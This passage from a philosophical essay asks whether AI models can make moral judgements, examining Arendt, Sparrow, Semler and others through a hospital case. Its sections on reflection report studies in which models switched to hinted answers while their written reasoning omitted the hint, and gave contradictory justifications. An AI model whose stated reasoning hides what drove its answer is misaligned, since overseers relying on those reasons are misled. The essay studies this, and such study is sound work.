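How well models appear to do also depends on the comparison with people, which the studies make in different ways or not at all. Kilov and colleagues compared models with the best of several human answers, so the average person might have done worse. In a 2025 study that Zhu and Lazar cite, people rated a model's moral advice about as highly as an expert ethicist's, but these ratings show how persuasive the advice was, not whether it was right. Kasat and colleagues took their human figures from earlier research. Neither Libert and colleagues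 nor Shaw and colleagues tested any people.

Rewording the notes would probably not change a doctor's mind 99 times in 100. She might well be harsher late in a bad shift, and if someone asked her the same question 100 times, she would remember her last answer. Her inconsistencies differ from those of other doctors, so a second opinion helps to correct them. If hundreds of hospitals use one model, the same wording could shift its verdict in the same direction in all of them.

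The models in these studies all date from before the summer of 2026, and some are much older. Kilov and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their finding about cluttered cases may no longer hold for the best systems. The finding about wording, by contrast, appears in both van Nuenen and Sachdeva's older models and Libert and colleagues' newer ones, including GPT-5.4, whose choices shifted by as much as 97 points.

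## Whether moral judgement needs a reflective agent

Even if a better model gave the doctor the same sound advice however she described her patient, some philosophers would deny that it had judged. They think judging is an activity that requires a certain kind of agent, and that better verdicts would not turn a program into one.

Most writers on this question discuss moral agency rather than judgement. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Judging may require less. A historian can judge a general who died two centuries ago without acting on that judgement, and Arendt's spectator judges events in which he takes no part. So an argument that machines can't be responsible agents doesn't by itself show that they can't judge.

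### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One rests on uncodifiability: if nobody can put moral judgement into rules, nobody can program it. The other would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights within the laws of war but doesn't treat the harm he causes as a reason against causing it. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, even if he killed only those whom a decent soldier would have killed. A machine, they think, is in his position. Applied to judgement, the argument runs:

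1. Someone judges morally only if she decides for moral reasons, and not merely in line with them.
2. To decide for a reason, she must have states such as beliefs and desires, and must take something to count for or against an act.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. So machines do not judge morally, even when their verdicts are right.

The distinction in the first premise matters on the ward. One program might recommend accepting the man's refusal because he understands the risk, and another because the hospital needs his bed. Both make the same recommendation, but no hospital should want the second program.

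Semler rejects the third premise. Some philosophers explain a belief as an internal representation, others as a pattern in behaviour, and others as a state with the right causal links to perception and action. None of these theories includes feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she packs her passport for Zurich because of that belief, but there is nothing it feels like to have it. On the most popular account, a desire is likewise whatever works with beliefs to produce action. A machine that believed helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right would therefore help him for a moral reason.

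The danger is that these theories make it too easy for something to count as having beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people predict a chess program best by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that this is a strategy for prediction and assumes nothing about what the program is really like.

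Semler's more demanding test is whether an agent would have decided differently if the moral reasons had been different. Someone dividing money between two people, for example, should change her mind if she learns that one of them stole from the other. The sociopathic soldier fails this test, because he would presumably shoot prisoners if the law allowed it. The test would also distinguish the two programs on the ward. The program that attends to the patient's understanding would change its advice if he turned out to think that the antibiotic was poison, but not if the ward filled up. The other program would do the reverse. The soldier's case is therefore a good reason to look beyond verdicts, but not to think that every machine would fail.

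### Feeling

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as the pain of a burn. Access consciousness is the availability of information to memory and reasoning. Semler thinks moral agency clearly requires access consciousness, so her dispute with other philosophers is about whether it also requires phenomenal consciousness. They make the question more precise by imagining a zombie, a being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without being in pain.

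The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are moral zombies:

1. A moral agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons and care about what its acts do to others.
2. Only a being with some experience of pleasure and pain can do that.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. A doctor who has never had a serious infection can know what she is asking of her patient, because she has been ill and frightened in other ways.

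Semler replies by asking which of the abilities needed for moral agency require feeling. Grasping moral concepts might be one. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares "wrong" to "red", arguing that a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could reason about colours quite well but would not grasp why some colours calm people. Semler answers that the woman does have the concept of red and can learn that blue is calming. Similarly, a being that felt no pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

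Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the possible injury, treat it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. Feelings often help people with all three, but they can also mislead, as when a doctor's fear of a lawsuit makes her press a patient too hard. As far as Semler can see, information from sources other than feelings could support each part.

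Empathy looks harder to replace. Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that human moral decisions depend on, including empathy. Semler distinguishes affective empathy, sharing what someone feels, from cognitive empathy, representing it correctly. Psychopaths are usually good at representing feelings but poor at sharing them, and some philosophers conclude that morality depends on sharing them. But psychopaths may understand morality and not care to follow it, or their moral failings may come from poor self-control. A program with only cognitive empathy could still work out that the man on the ward is terrified and that another conversation may make his fear worse.

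Semler points out that people who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally, and that many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody knows what that suffering is like for the octopus. These examples don't count against Véliz's position, since everyone in them has felt something. Semler concedes this, and also that her conclusion is partly speculative, because no known being understands morality without feeling anything. She argues that her opponents must explain why moral understanding requires even a small amount of experience. That is a fair demand, but it leaves the requirement unproven rather than refuted. The zombie can't settle the matter, because its inventors stipulate that it can do everything people can do, but without feeling.

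Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, tries to refute the claim that moral agents must be conscious. He argues that people can't check whether anyone else is conscious, yet they are competent at telling who is a moral agent, so consciousness can't be part of what they look for. He acknowledges that people may reasonably take other humans to be conscious, and restricts the argument to non-humans. But this leaves the argument with little support, because it depends on people's competence at identifying moral agents, and they are least sure about animals and machines.

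### Whose decision it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With treatment, his father will probably live for another decade in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide what to do, so he follows the advice of an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, and he sleeps well. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow, and if he later comes to think that the advice was wrong, his remorse will be about what he himself did.

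Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and nobody else can take it off her hands.
2. A being can face a dilemma in this way only if it makes sense to suppose that it might feel remorse.
3. This makes sense only for a being with a life that guilt could blight, and with a face and body that could show real remorse as distinct from a pretence.
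4. Machines have no such lives or bodies, so no moral decision is ever a decision for them.

He adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound when a person of long experience says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life history to give its words that weight, so it can advise only as a book can.

Adam's story establishes less than this. If he had asked Gaita instead of an app, the decision would still have been his, and nobody would infer that Gaita hadn't judged. The case against the app therefore has to rest on authority and remorse. Authority is a doubtful ground, because some advice is good whoever gives it. If the doctor learned from the app that the infection, rather than the drug, may have killed the patient's friend, the doctor could check this, and the app's lack of a past would be irrelevant. Sparrow allows for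 such help and compares it to learning some ethical theory. But he thinks the most valuable advice comes from people who have faced something similar. He is surely right about how people treat advice, even if he is wrong about what makes a verdict correct.

Sparrow's stronger argument concerns remorse. A language model will write a moving apology whenever someone asks for one, and Sparrow thinks no amount of such output could remove the doubt about whether the remorse is real. This is a strong argument against giving machines standing, meaning a place among those who can answer for a verdict afterwards, but a weaker argument against the idea that they can judge. A doctor who had lost the capacity for remorse after a brain injury might still recognise, better than her colleagues, that a patient's calm refusal came from panic.

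### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a Canadian philosopher and computer scientist, drew a distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation at hand. Smith builds on a complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland that computers don't give a damn. In outline:

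1. Someone who judges is trying to get the world right, and not only her description of it.
2. To do this, she must tell the two apart, and care enough to give up the description when the world doesn't fit it.
3. Present computers work on descriptions whose truth matters only to the people who use them.
4. So present computers reckon and do not judge.

Suppose a patient's record says "capacity: yes", but at three in the morning he is talking to somebody who isn't there. A program that only reckons keeps using the entry, while a doctor disregards it because she cares about the patient's actual condition, which the entry was only meant to record.

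Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate a related worry with a thought experiment, which Freire and colleagues retell. A clever octopus taps the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. The impersonation works until a reply depends on something the octopus has never been able to observe. A language model whose only information about the patient comes from the doctor has a similar limitation. A consultant whom the doctor telephones at home also relies on the doctor's description, but has met frightened people before.

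Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. The network developed an internal representation of which squares were occupied. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed, which showed that the network used it. Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a network isn't enough to show this. Training on symbols can therefore produce a representation of a state of affairs that guides the network's output.

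Still, if somebody knocked the pieces off a real board, the Othello network would carry on predicting moves. On Smith's argument, the state of the real board must override the network's representation of it. A program on the ward could come closer to this if it checked its entries against fresh observations, asked for a new assessment when they differed and withdrew its earlier advice. It would then meet the part of his second premise about telling a description from the world. Whether it would also care depends on whether caring is more than reliably acting this way, which is the same question as in the dispute about feeling.

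### Borrowed verdicts

Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine. Its builders have recorded centuries of human moral decisions, each with the physical facts of the situation. The machine gathers the facts of its own case, finds a past case that matches in every relevant respect, and does what the person in that case did. In a hostage crisis, it would copy an earlier negotiator. If that negotiator was cautious and the situation then changed, the machine might suddenly copy an aggressive one.

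The machine is a counterexample to the objection from uncodifiability. It contains no moral principles, yet it responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, because it does what people did when those reasons were present. Gudmunsen assumes here that two situations can't differ morally without differing in their facts. He answers the possible objection that the judgement isn't the machine's own by arguing that the database is a central part of the machine, as a brain is of a person.

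He still denies that the machine is a moral agent:

1. The machine treats what a human did as conclusive evidence of what to do.
2. To rely on others in this way about right and wrong is moral deference.
3. An agent that can only defer on moral matters does not act on values of its own, so it is not autonomous.
4. An agent that is not autonomous is not responsible, and so is not a moral agent.

Philosophers often introduce moral deference with Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat. A reliable friend tells her that eating it is wrong, and she accepts this without thinking further. Hills argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to apply the explanation to similar cases. She might not realise, for instance, that her friend's reasons apply to chicken.

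Gudmunsen thinks Hills's complaint does not apply to the machine, because the machine responds to moral reasons and so understands them. But he also says it might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it responds to. By Hills's standard, that inability would be a lack of understanding, which seems a better reason than a lack of autonomy to deny that the machine judges. If the doctor asked why she should accept the refusal, the machine could only retrieve what some earlier doctor had said.

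Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems defer too, including those that learn from human feedback and, as a borderline case, language models. This matters if, as AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues, a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make moral judgements of its own. But children also start with other people's verdicts, and they stop deferring to their parents when they can work out new cases and reject some of what they were taught. A language model does not look up one matching case, and it can produce objections to a common opinion. It would still be deferring if it could never use reasons to revise what it learned in training.

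Gudmunsen's remedy is to let artificial agents evolve rather than design them, because he thinks an action is not autonomous if its main causal source is what another agent did. Two identical programs could then differ in autonomy because of their histories. Some philosophers accept that result for people who were manipulated. This difference may well matter for blame, but it is odd to say that one program judges a patient's case and its duplicate does not.

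### Changing the meaning of "agent"

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set aside most of these disputes in their 2004 paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents". They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They separate accountability from responsibility. A program can be the source of a harm, and people can correct or delete it, but blaming it would make no sense.

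This definition lets investigators name what caused the harm when a hospital program has learned to send the wrong patients home and no engineer was careless. But Purves and colleagues could accept it and still say that the program doesn't act for moral reasons. Semler, who agrees that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, calls this account highly revisionary. The definition doesn't rebut the five arguments, because "agent" has a different meaning in their conclusions.

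In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) requires a functional moral agent to recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation, process them as such and respond appropriately, not merely to have harmful or helpful effects. Such an agent is therefore better than Kant's merchant, who gives honest change because it is good for business, but it does not act from duty in Kant's sense. She answers the objection that the programmers really make the decisions by arguing that a chess program easily beats the people who wrote it, so they can hardly be choosing its moves. She grants that such agents lack consciousness, intentionality and free will and are not responsible for anything, and she considers "agency without responsibility" the central mark of AI systems.

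So Misselhorn too leaves most of the five conclusions unchallenged. She claims that a real ability remains even if one accepts them, which is compatible with what Sparrow and Smith say. She then weakens this claim by making the ability depend on people who interpret the machine as a moral agent. She thinks a chatbot that recognises people in a mental crisis would no longer be a moral agent if it went on running after humanity had died out, because nobody would be left to interpret it as one. The last human being, however, would still be a full moral agent.

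Semler could not accept this, because a machine whose beliefs existed only in its users' interpretation would not act for reasons of its own. The Othello experiment is some evidence for Semler's view, because altering the network's internal board changes its predictions whether or not anyone reads them. People choose to call the result a "legal move", but what produces it inside the network does not depend on that choice.

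### Two kinds of reflection

Several of the arguments depend on whether a machine can reflect, which can mean two things. Reflection can be an experience, such as the discomfort of doubting a decision one has already announced, or the company one keeps with oneself in Arendt's two-in-one. It can also be a function, in which a system examines the grounds for its verdict and revises the verdict if they are bad. People usually have the experience while they perform the function. Researchers can test whether a machine performs the function, but they have no agreed test for whether it has the experience.

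A system can examine its grounds only if it has some access to them. Language models write out reasons, so one test is whether those reasons produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

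Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault without planting anything. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another, and then whether the second was greater than the first. Some models tended to say yes both times and justify each answer with different facts. This happened in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

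A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In August 2025 the research organisation METR reported tests with hints so complicated that models couldn't use them without working them out in writing. The writing then almost always revealed the hint. But a model can reach a verdict of "accept" on the man with the infection without any written working. It could choose "accept" because the doctor sounded impatient, then write a page about autonomy without mentioning the doctor's tone.

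People do this too. In 2012 the Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of the moral statements people had just rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. If reflection requires reliable knowledge of one's own reasons, people often fall short too. But a person who is caught out may be embarrassed and remember it next time, while a conversation does not change an ordinary chatbot's parameters.

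### Reporting what happens inside

A harder test is whether a model can report on its own internal states. In a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not how it had reached the answer.

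In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, published a test that a model can't pass by repeating textbooks. He isolated the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by subtracting the model's activity for ordinary text. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the injection strength and network depth that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own words.

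In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Its answers about what it had meant therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier states and were easy to manipulate.

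This ability is limited. It failed four times out of five under the best conditions, and the reports concerned single concepts, not the grounds of a moral verdict. Lindsey was also testing his own company's models. The results are not evidence about feeling, since a program could detect a pattern in its activity without experiencing anything. They do count against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that language models lack metacognition entirely. On that view, a model's "I'm not sure" never expresses an internal signal.

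The March 2025 study also raises a difficulty for that view. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found activity that made the model decline to answer by default, and other activity that suppressed this default when a name was familiar. Asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model answered that it didn't know him. When the researchers switched on the activity for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. Its admission of ignorance had depended on an internal state that imperfectly tracked whether the name was familiar.

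None of this shows a model revising a moral view because it found a bad reason behind that view. To test that, researchers could add an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's accent, confirm that it changes the model's verdict, and ask the model to check its reasons. The model would have to identify the accent as the cause and correct for it, while keeping verdicts that rested on good reasons.

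### Only a next-word distribution

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim, more sweepingly, that a language model's judgement is "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context". In their view, the model does not evaluate moral weight. They describe a text as a random walk from word to word, and a conclusion as just the point where the walk stops.

The description is correct as far as it goes. But the rules of probability allow anyone to write the probability of a whole text, from any source, as a product of next-word probabilities:

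P(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

The same description fits the notes that the doctor types about her patient. Each possible next word has some probability given what she has already written, and one could call her conclusion the place where her walk from word to word stopped. Nobody would infer from this that she hadn't thought about him. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reply that a language model really does calculate these probabilities, whereas an observer only uses them to summarise what the doctor does. That difference is real, but it concerns the form of the model's output and doesn't settle what goes into calculating it.

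The Othello network also outputs only a probability for each next move. Yet it keeps track of the board, and only this description explains why altering its internal representation of one square changes which moves it predicts. Describing a mechanism doesn't generally rule out a higher-level description. For example, an account of the doctor's nerve cells doesn't rule out her concern for her patient.

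But the higher-level description is justified only if it helps predict what the model will do. If a model weighs the man's autonomy against his life, its advice should change if he turns out not to understand the risk, and stay the same if the doctor only rewords her question. At present this prediction often fails. Libert and colleagues measured large swings after changes of wording. Researchers would have better grounds for the description if they found a representation of the patient's understanding inside a model, altered it as Li and colleagues altered a model's representation of the Othello board, and saw the advice change accordingly.

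## Whether a machine could meet Arendt's conditions

Arendt criticised the officials who planned American policy in Vietnam by comparing them to a computer. Her essay "Lying in Politics", published in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, discussed the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of how the government had made its decisions about Vietnam, parts of which American newspapers had published that year. She called the planners problem-solvers and described how they translated what they knew into numbers and gave percentages for the risks and returns of each option. She wrote that they "did not judge, they calculated", and that their memos read as if someone had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia.

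Better arithmetic would have fixed part of what Arendt complained about. She says a government can't simply choose an action that might start a general war, even if the odds are eighty to twenty against war, because the risk is so enormous. Suppose success is worth 1 point and a general war is worth −*L* points. The expected value of the action is then 0.8 − 0.2*L*, which is negative whenever *L* is above 4. Anyone who took the stakes seriously would set *L* far higher than that, so a correct calculation would also rule out the action.

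But Arendt also calls the risk incalculable, and her main complaint is that the planners' numbers were no longer based on the facts. In 1961, intelligence analysts reported that 80 to 90 per cent of the Viet Cong were local recruits. The US government later bombed North Vietnam anyway, partly on the theory that the revolt would die out without outside support. One writer had suggested that Ho Chi Minh might disown the war in the South to save his new factories, and the presidential adviser Walt Rostow treated this guess as a fact. More careful calculation would not have helped, because the planners' inputs were wrong.

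Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, quoted Arendt's remark in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what people typed and turning their sentences into questions. If someone complained about "everybody", it could ask who in particular they were thinking of. Weizenbaum was startled when people quickly became emotionally involved with the program, according to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023).

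Weizenbaum wrote that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes be correct, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary by the Social Science Research Council, he distinguished deciding, which can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes his remark that "judgment" is the wrong word for a logical process with only one possible outcome. A chatbot that draws its words at random has many possible outcomes, but Weizenbaum is unlikely to have counted that in its favour, since he also said that computers could flip coins in very sophisticated ways.

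### Stader's reply

In 2024 the philosopher Daniel Stader argued that calculation is not replacing judgement and never could, because it depends on judgement at every stage. For him, judging is an activity in which someone connects a particular thing with something general, for a purpose, as a member of a community with a past and an open future. A football referee has a rule book, but to decide whether a handball was intentional he has to interpret it in the light of what the rules are for. Stader thinks algorithms have no purposes of their own, and he defends three theses about them:

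1. Nobody can define or understand an algorithm without referring to a purpose outside it. Someone could describe every step in a traffic light's program and still not know what a traffic light is.
2. Algorithms come from clusters of judgements. A recipe can call for a dash of salt, but whoever programs a baking machine must decide exactly how much salt to add, when and where.
3. People can use an algorithm's output only in a prejudiced way.

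"Prejudice" here means what it does for Arendt, an old judgement that people keep using without re-examining it. This isn't always bad, since nobody has time to judge everything afresh. Stader argues that an algorithm cannot re-examine the judgements built into it. People can still use its output thoughtfully if they know what those judgements were, so he wants developers to disclose them. One of his examples is Delphi, the model trained on people's everyday verdicts. Asked "Can I kill a tyrant?", it answered that this was wrong, but when he capitalised "Tyrant", it answered that it was okay.

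MedEthEx fits the theses well, because a doctor who follows its advice relies on what some ethicists once thought about a few sample cases.

Systems that learn from large amounts of data fit this account less well. A commentator on Stader's paper points out that Delphi's programmers never made a judgement about killing tyrants. Its answer draws on many people's judgements without repeating any one of them. The commentator therefore separates structural prejudices, which come from the programmers, from exemplary ones, which come from the people whose judgements make up the data. Disclosure mostly reveals the structural kind. Even if a company published every choice its engineers made, the doctor couldn't trace a language model's advice about her patient to anyone's opinion of such patients.

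The third thesis needs a qualification too. Stader contrasts the fixed quantities in an algorithm with the ambiguous language in which people judge and revise their concepts. But language models also work with ambiguous language. If the doctor asks one whether to press her patient or give up, it can question her framing of the case by replying that she has overlooked other options. What it learned in training stays fixed as it replies, and Stader could fairly say that this was the basis he meant. But it stays fixed because of how companies run these systems today, which they could change.

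Even if all three theses are true, they don't show that a machine can't judge. A young doctor can judge, though she got her purposes from her parents and teachers. Stader himself, following the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, holds that human judgement always rests on inherited assumptions. So depending on other people's judgements can't disqualify a machine. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who are among the firmest sceptics about language models, say that how judgement works in these models is a central open question.

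The theses also do not remove Arendt's and Weizenbaum's worry. Stader says that the planners of the Vietnam War did judge, but badly, when they took their calculations for an adequate picture of reality. Similarly, a hospital that lets a program settle refusals of treatment has made a judgement, but only about whether the program is good enough. If nobody then thinks about the man whose friend died, no person has judged his case, and if anything did, it was the program.

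### A case without a ready rule

Arendt's judge has no ready rule that settles the case. A trained model appears to fail this condition. While its parameters stay fixed, it is a mathematical function that assigns the same probabilities to the next word whenever it receives the same text. One could say that it has extracted an unstated rule from its examples and applies that rule to every patient.

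The argument that machines cannot judge because their computation follows rules would also exclude people if brains obey physical laws. Kant and Arendt used "rule" to mean something the judge can bring the case under, and nobody can use billions of parameters that way. Generalising from examples therefore differs from applying a ready-made rule in their sense.

Generalising from examples isn't necessarily judging, since a spam filter does it too. In reflecting judgement, a person looks for a general idea that fits the case. A doctor might realise that her patient is refusing a drug out of loyalty to a dead friend, rather than from error or panic, because taking it would feel like agreeing that the friend's death was just bad luck. MedEthEx has no score for that kind of loyalty. If the doctor hadn't thought of it, a language model might well suggest it, because novels and memoirs contain people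 like her patient.

Arendt warns about examples in her essay on Vietnam. The older officials, whom she calls cold warriors, relied more on historical parallels than on numbers. They saw every conciliatory gesture as a second Munich, and Lyndon Johnson, then Vice-President, came back from Saigon calling President Diem the "Churchill of Asia". In her view, these parallels ruined their capacity for judgement as effectively as calculation ruined the problem-solvers'. Someone who judges from examples must be able to notice when one doesn't fit.

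That is close to Beiner's milder reading of the condition, which is that a judge may use general descriptions if she would notice when they fail. Language models don't yet notice such failures reliably, as Libert and colleagues showed in simulations where Claude Sonnet 4.6 habitually disclosed data.

Stader would add that a neural network has no future, because it only repeats a calculation with new inputs. A doctor who loses this patient will probably look at the next refusal differently, whereas an ordinary chatbot processes it with the same parameters as before. Developers could let a system learn from its cases, but a hospital might not want an adviser that keeps changing after testing. On the milder reading, then, the obstacle is how current systems are designed. The strict reading would exclude most doctors too, so it is not much use as a standard for machines.

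### Averages and standpoints

A program can take account of other people's views by averaging them. Suppose four people rate how hard the doctor should press her patient, from −10 (leave him alone) to +10 (use every honest argument). The patient gives −8, his dead friend's sister −6, and a nurse and a pharmacist +5 each. The average is −1, so the program would advise the doctor to accept the patient's refusal.

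Now three more nurses arrive, repeat what the first one said and also give +5. The average rises to about +1.6, and the program advises pressing him. Someone judging in Arendt's sense would have no reason to change her mind, because the new nurses have shown her nothing she hadn't already considered. (If they were confirming a doubtful fact independently, that would be different.)

Suppose instead that the sister mentions that her brother was already dying when he took his first tablet. She still thinks the hospital should leave the patient alone, so her rating stays at −6 and the average at −1. But she has removed the patient's main reason for refusing, and the doctor would surely want to tell him. Researchers could make both of these changes when testing a language model, to find out whether its answers depend on a count of opinions or on what people can see from where they stand.

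In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests language models might offer something better than an average. The American philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no childhood or social class to forget, and its training text describes an enormous range of lives. The model accumulates descriptions of identities where Rawls removed them, and Neuman calls the possible result a "view from everywhere".

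So far this is only a hypothesis. The abstract mentions data on how people, base models and fine-tuned models judge classic dilemmas, but the draft reports no results and only proposes tests. In one, a model with no assigned identity would choose a policy, then choose again as a rich or a poor person, and then again without being told which position it would occupy. Another uses invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves. If a model's decision changes only when these groups get familiar names, it is responding to associations with the names and not to who is worse off.

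Neuman also explains why a fair-sounding answer would be weak evidence that a model had reasoned impartially. The model could instead be averaging its training text, repeating the views of the educated institutions that write much of it, or producing the talk of fairness that its developers rewarded. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the public wants the doctor to insist and half wants her to leave the man alone, a model may recommend a gentle compromise that neither half believes in.

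Even if a model achieved a view from everywhere, this would differ from Arendt's enlarged mentality. Rawls's chooser sets her identity aside, and the model never had one, but Arendt's judge keeps hers. She may reach a view that almost nobody shares, as did the Germans who refused to take part in Nazi crimes.

Developers can get closer to enlarged mentality by prompting copies of a model to argue as the patient, the sister and the nurse before another copy reaches a conclusion. Neuman distinguishes three levels of success in such role-playing. A model may use a group's typical words, match its average opinions, or reproduce its members' trade-offs and disagreements. Only the last would help the doctor much. Even then, a simulated sister can't report what the real one saw, and if asked how her brother died, the model would probably generate a plausible story about an allergic reaction.

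A doctor who imagines the sister can make the same mistake, so in both cases somebody should ask her. It also matters why someone takes up other standpoints. The Pentagon's planners wrote scenarios for several audiences, including the Communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public. Arendt cites Richard Barnet, a former official, as saying that they misjudged every one. The planners wanted to know how to change each audience's mind, and had little interest in what it might know that they didn't.

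It is less clear whether a machine has a standpoint to start from. Neuman suggests that chatbots may seem impartial because they have nothing at stake, and that agents with lasting memories, roles and goals could become interested parties. A program that the hospital rewarded for freeing beds would have a standpoint of a sort, but to judge as Arendt describes, it would also need to set aside its interest in freeing beds, as she expects people to set aside their own interests.

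Averaging is a design choice that developers can drop. A machine could have a standpoint if that means a stable body of knowledge and commitments from which to consider other people's situations. If a standpoint is a place in the world among people who are born, fall ill and die, a machine is excluded in principle, whatever its design. Arendt probably assumed the second sense, but most of what she says about visiting other standpoints requires only the first.

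### A partner in the dialogue

A language model can criticise its own draft. Suppose the draft advises the doctor to accept the refusal on the grounds that the patient understands the risk. The model then writes that the notes record only that he listened politely, and it changes its advice to say that she should ask him to explain the risk in his own words. The revision is an improvement, and on the page the process closely resembles Arendt's two-in-one.

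The resemblance is weak evidence. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that the researchers who popularised chain-of-thought prompting used "reasoning" to mean producing intermediate text before an answer. That definition leaves open whether anything is thinking. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in language patterns that are insufficient evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that attributing psychological states to a machine isn't always a mistake.

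A model that checks its draft against its developers' written principles, as in Anthropic's method, is applying determining judgement to its own work. Eichmann could have done the same by checking each of his decisions against Hitler's law. Arendt's thinker must also be able to question the principles themselves. A language model will write objections to its developers' principles if asked, but in an ordinary chatbot these objections don't affect its next conversation.

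The two-in-one also needs a partner the thinker can't leave, as Arendt's murderer can't leave himself. If a chatbot gives a doctor bad advice, she can close the conversation and open another, in which the model has no trace of what it told her. The model therefore seems to have no such partner.

The lack of a lasting partner is an obstacle of present design, which developers could change. They could build a system that keeps a record of its advice, reads the record before advising again, and has to resolve any contradictions. After recommending that the man's refusal be accepted, the system would be told the next morning that he had died, and it would have to take his death into account with the next patient.

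Kant's maxim about agreeing with oneself can be read as a demand for consistency, which a system with such a record could meet. But Arendt's murderer can't stand his own company, even if he is consistent. Reading the maxim as a demand to be able to live with oneself fits her purpose better, since the Germans who refused to take part didn't do so because they spotted a contradiction. Meeting that demand seems to require feeling, so whether a machine could do so in principle depends on the unresolved dispute about machines and experience.

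### Answering for the verdict

In 1972 Weizenbaum wrote that humans were no longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. Berry credits him with foreseeing how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision.

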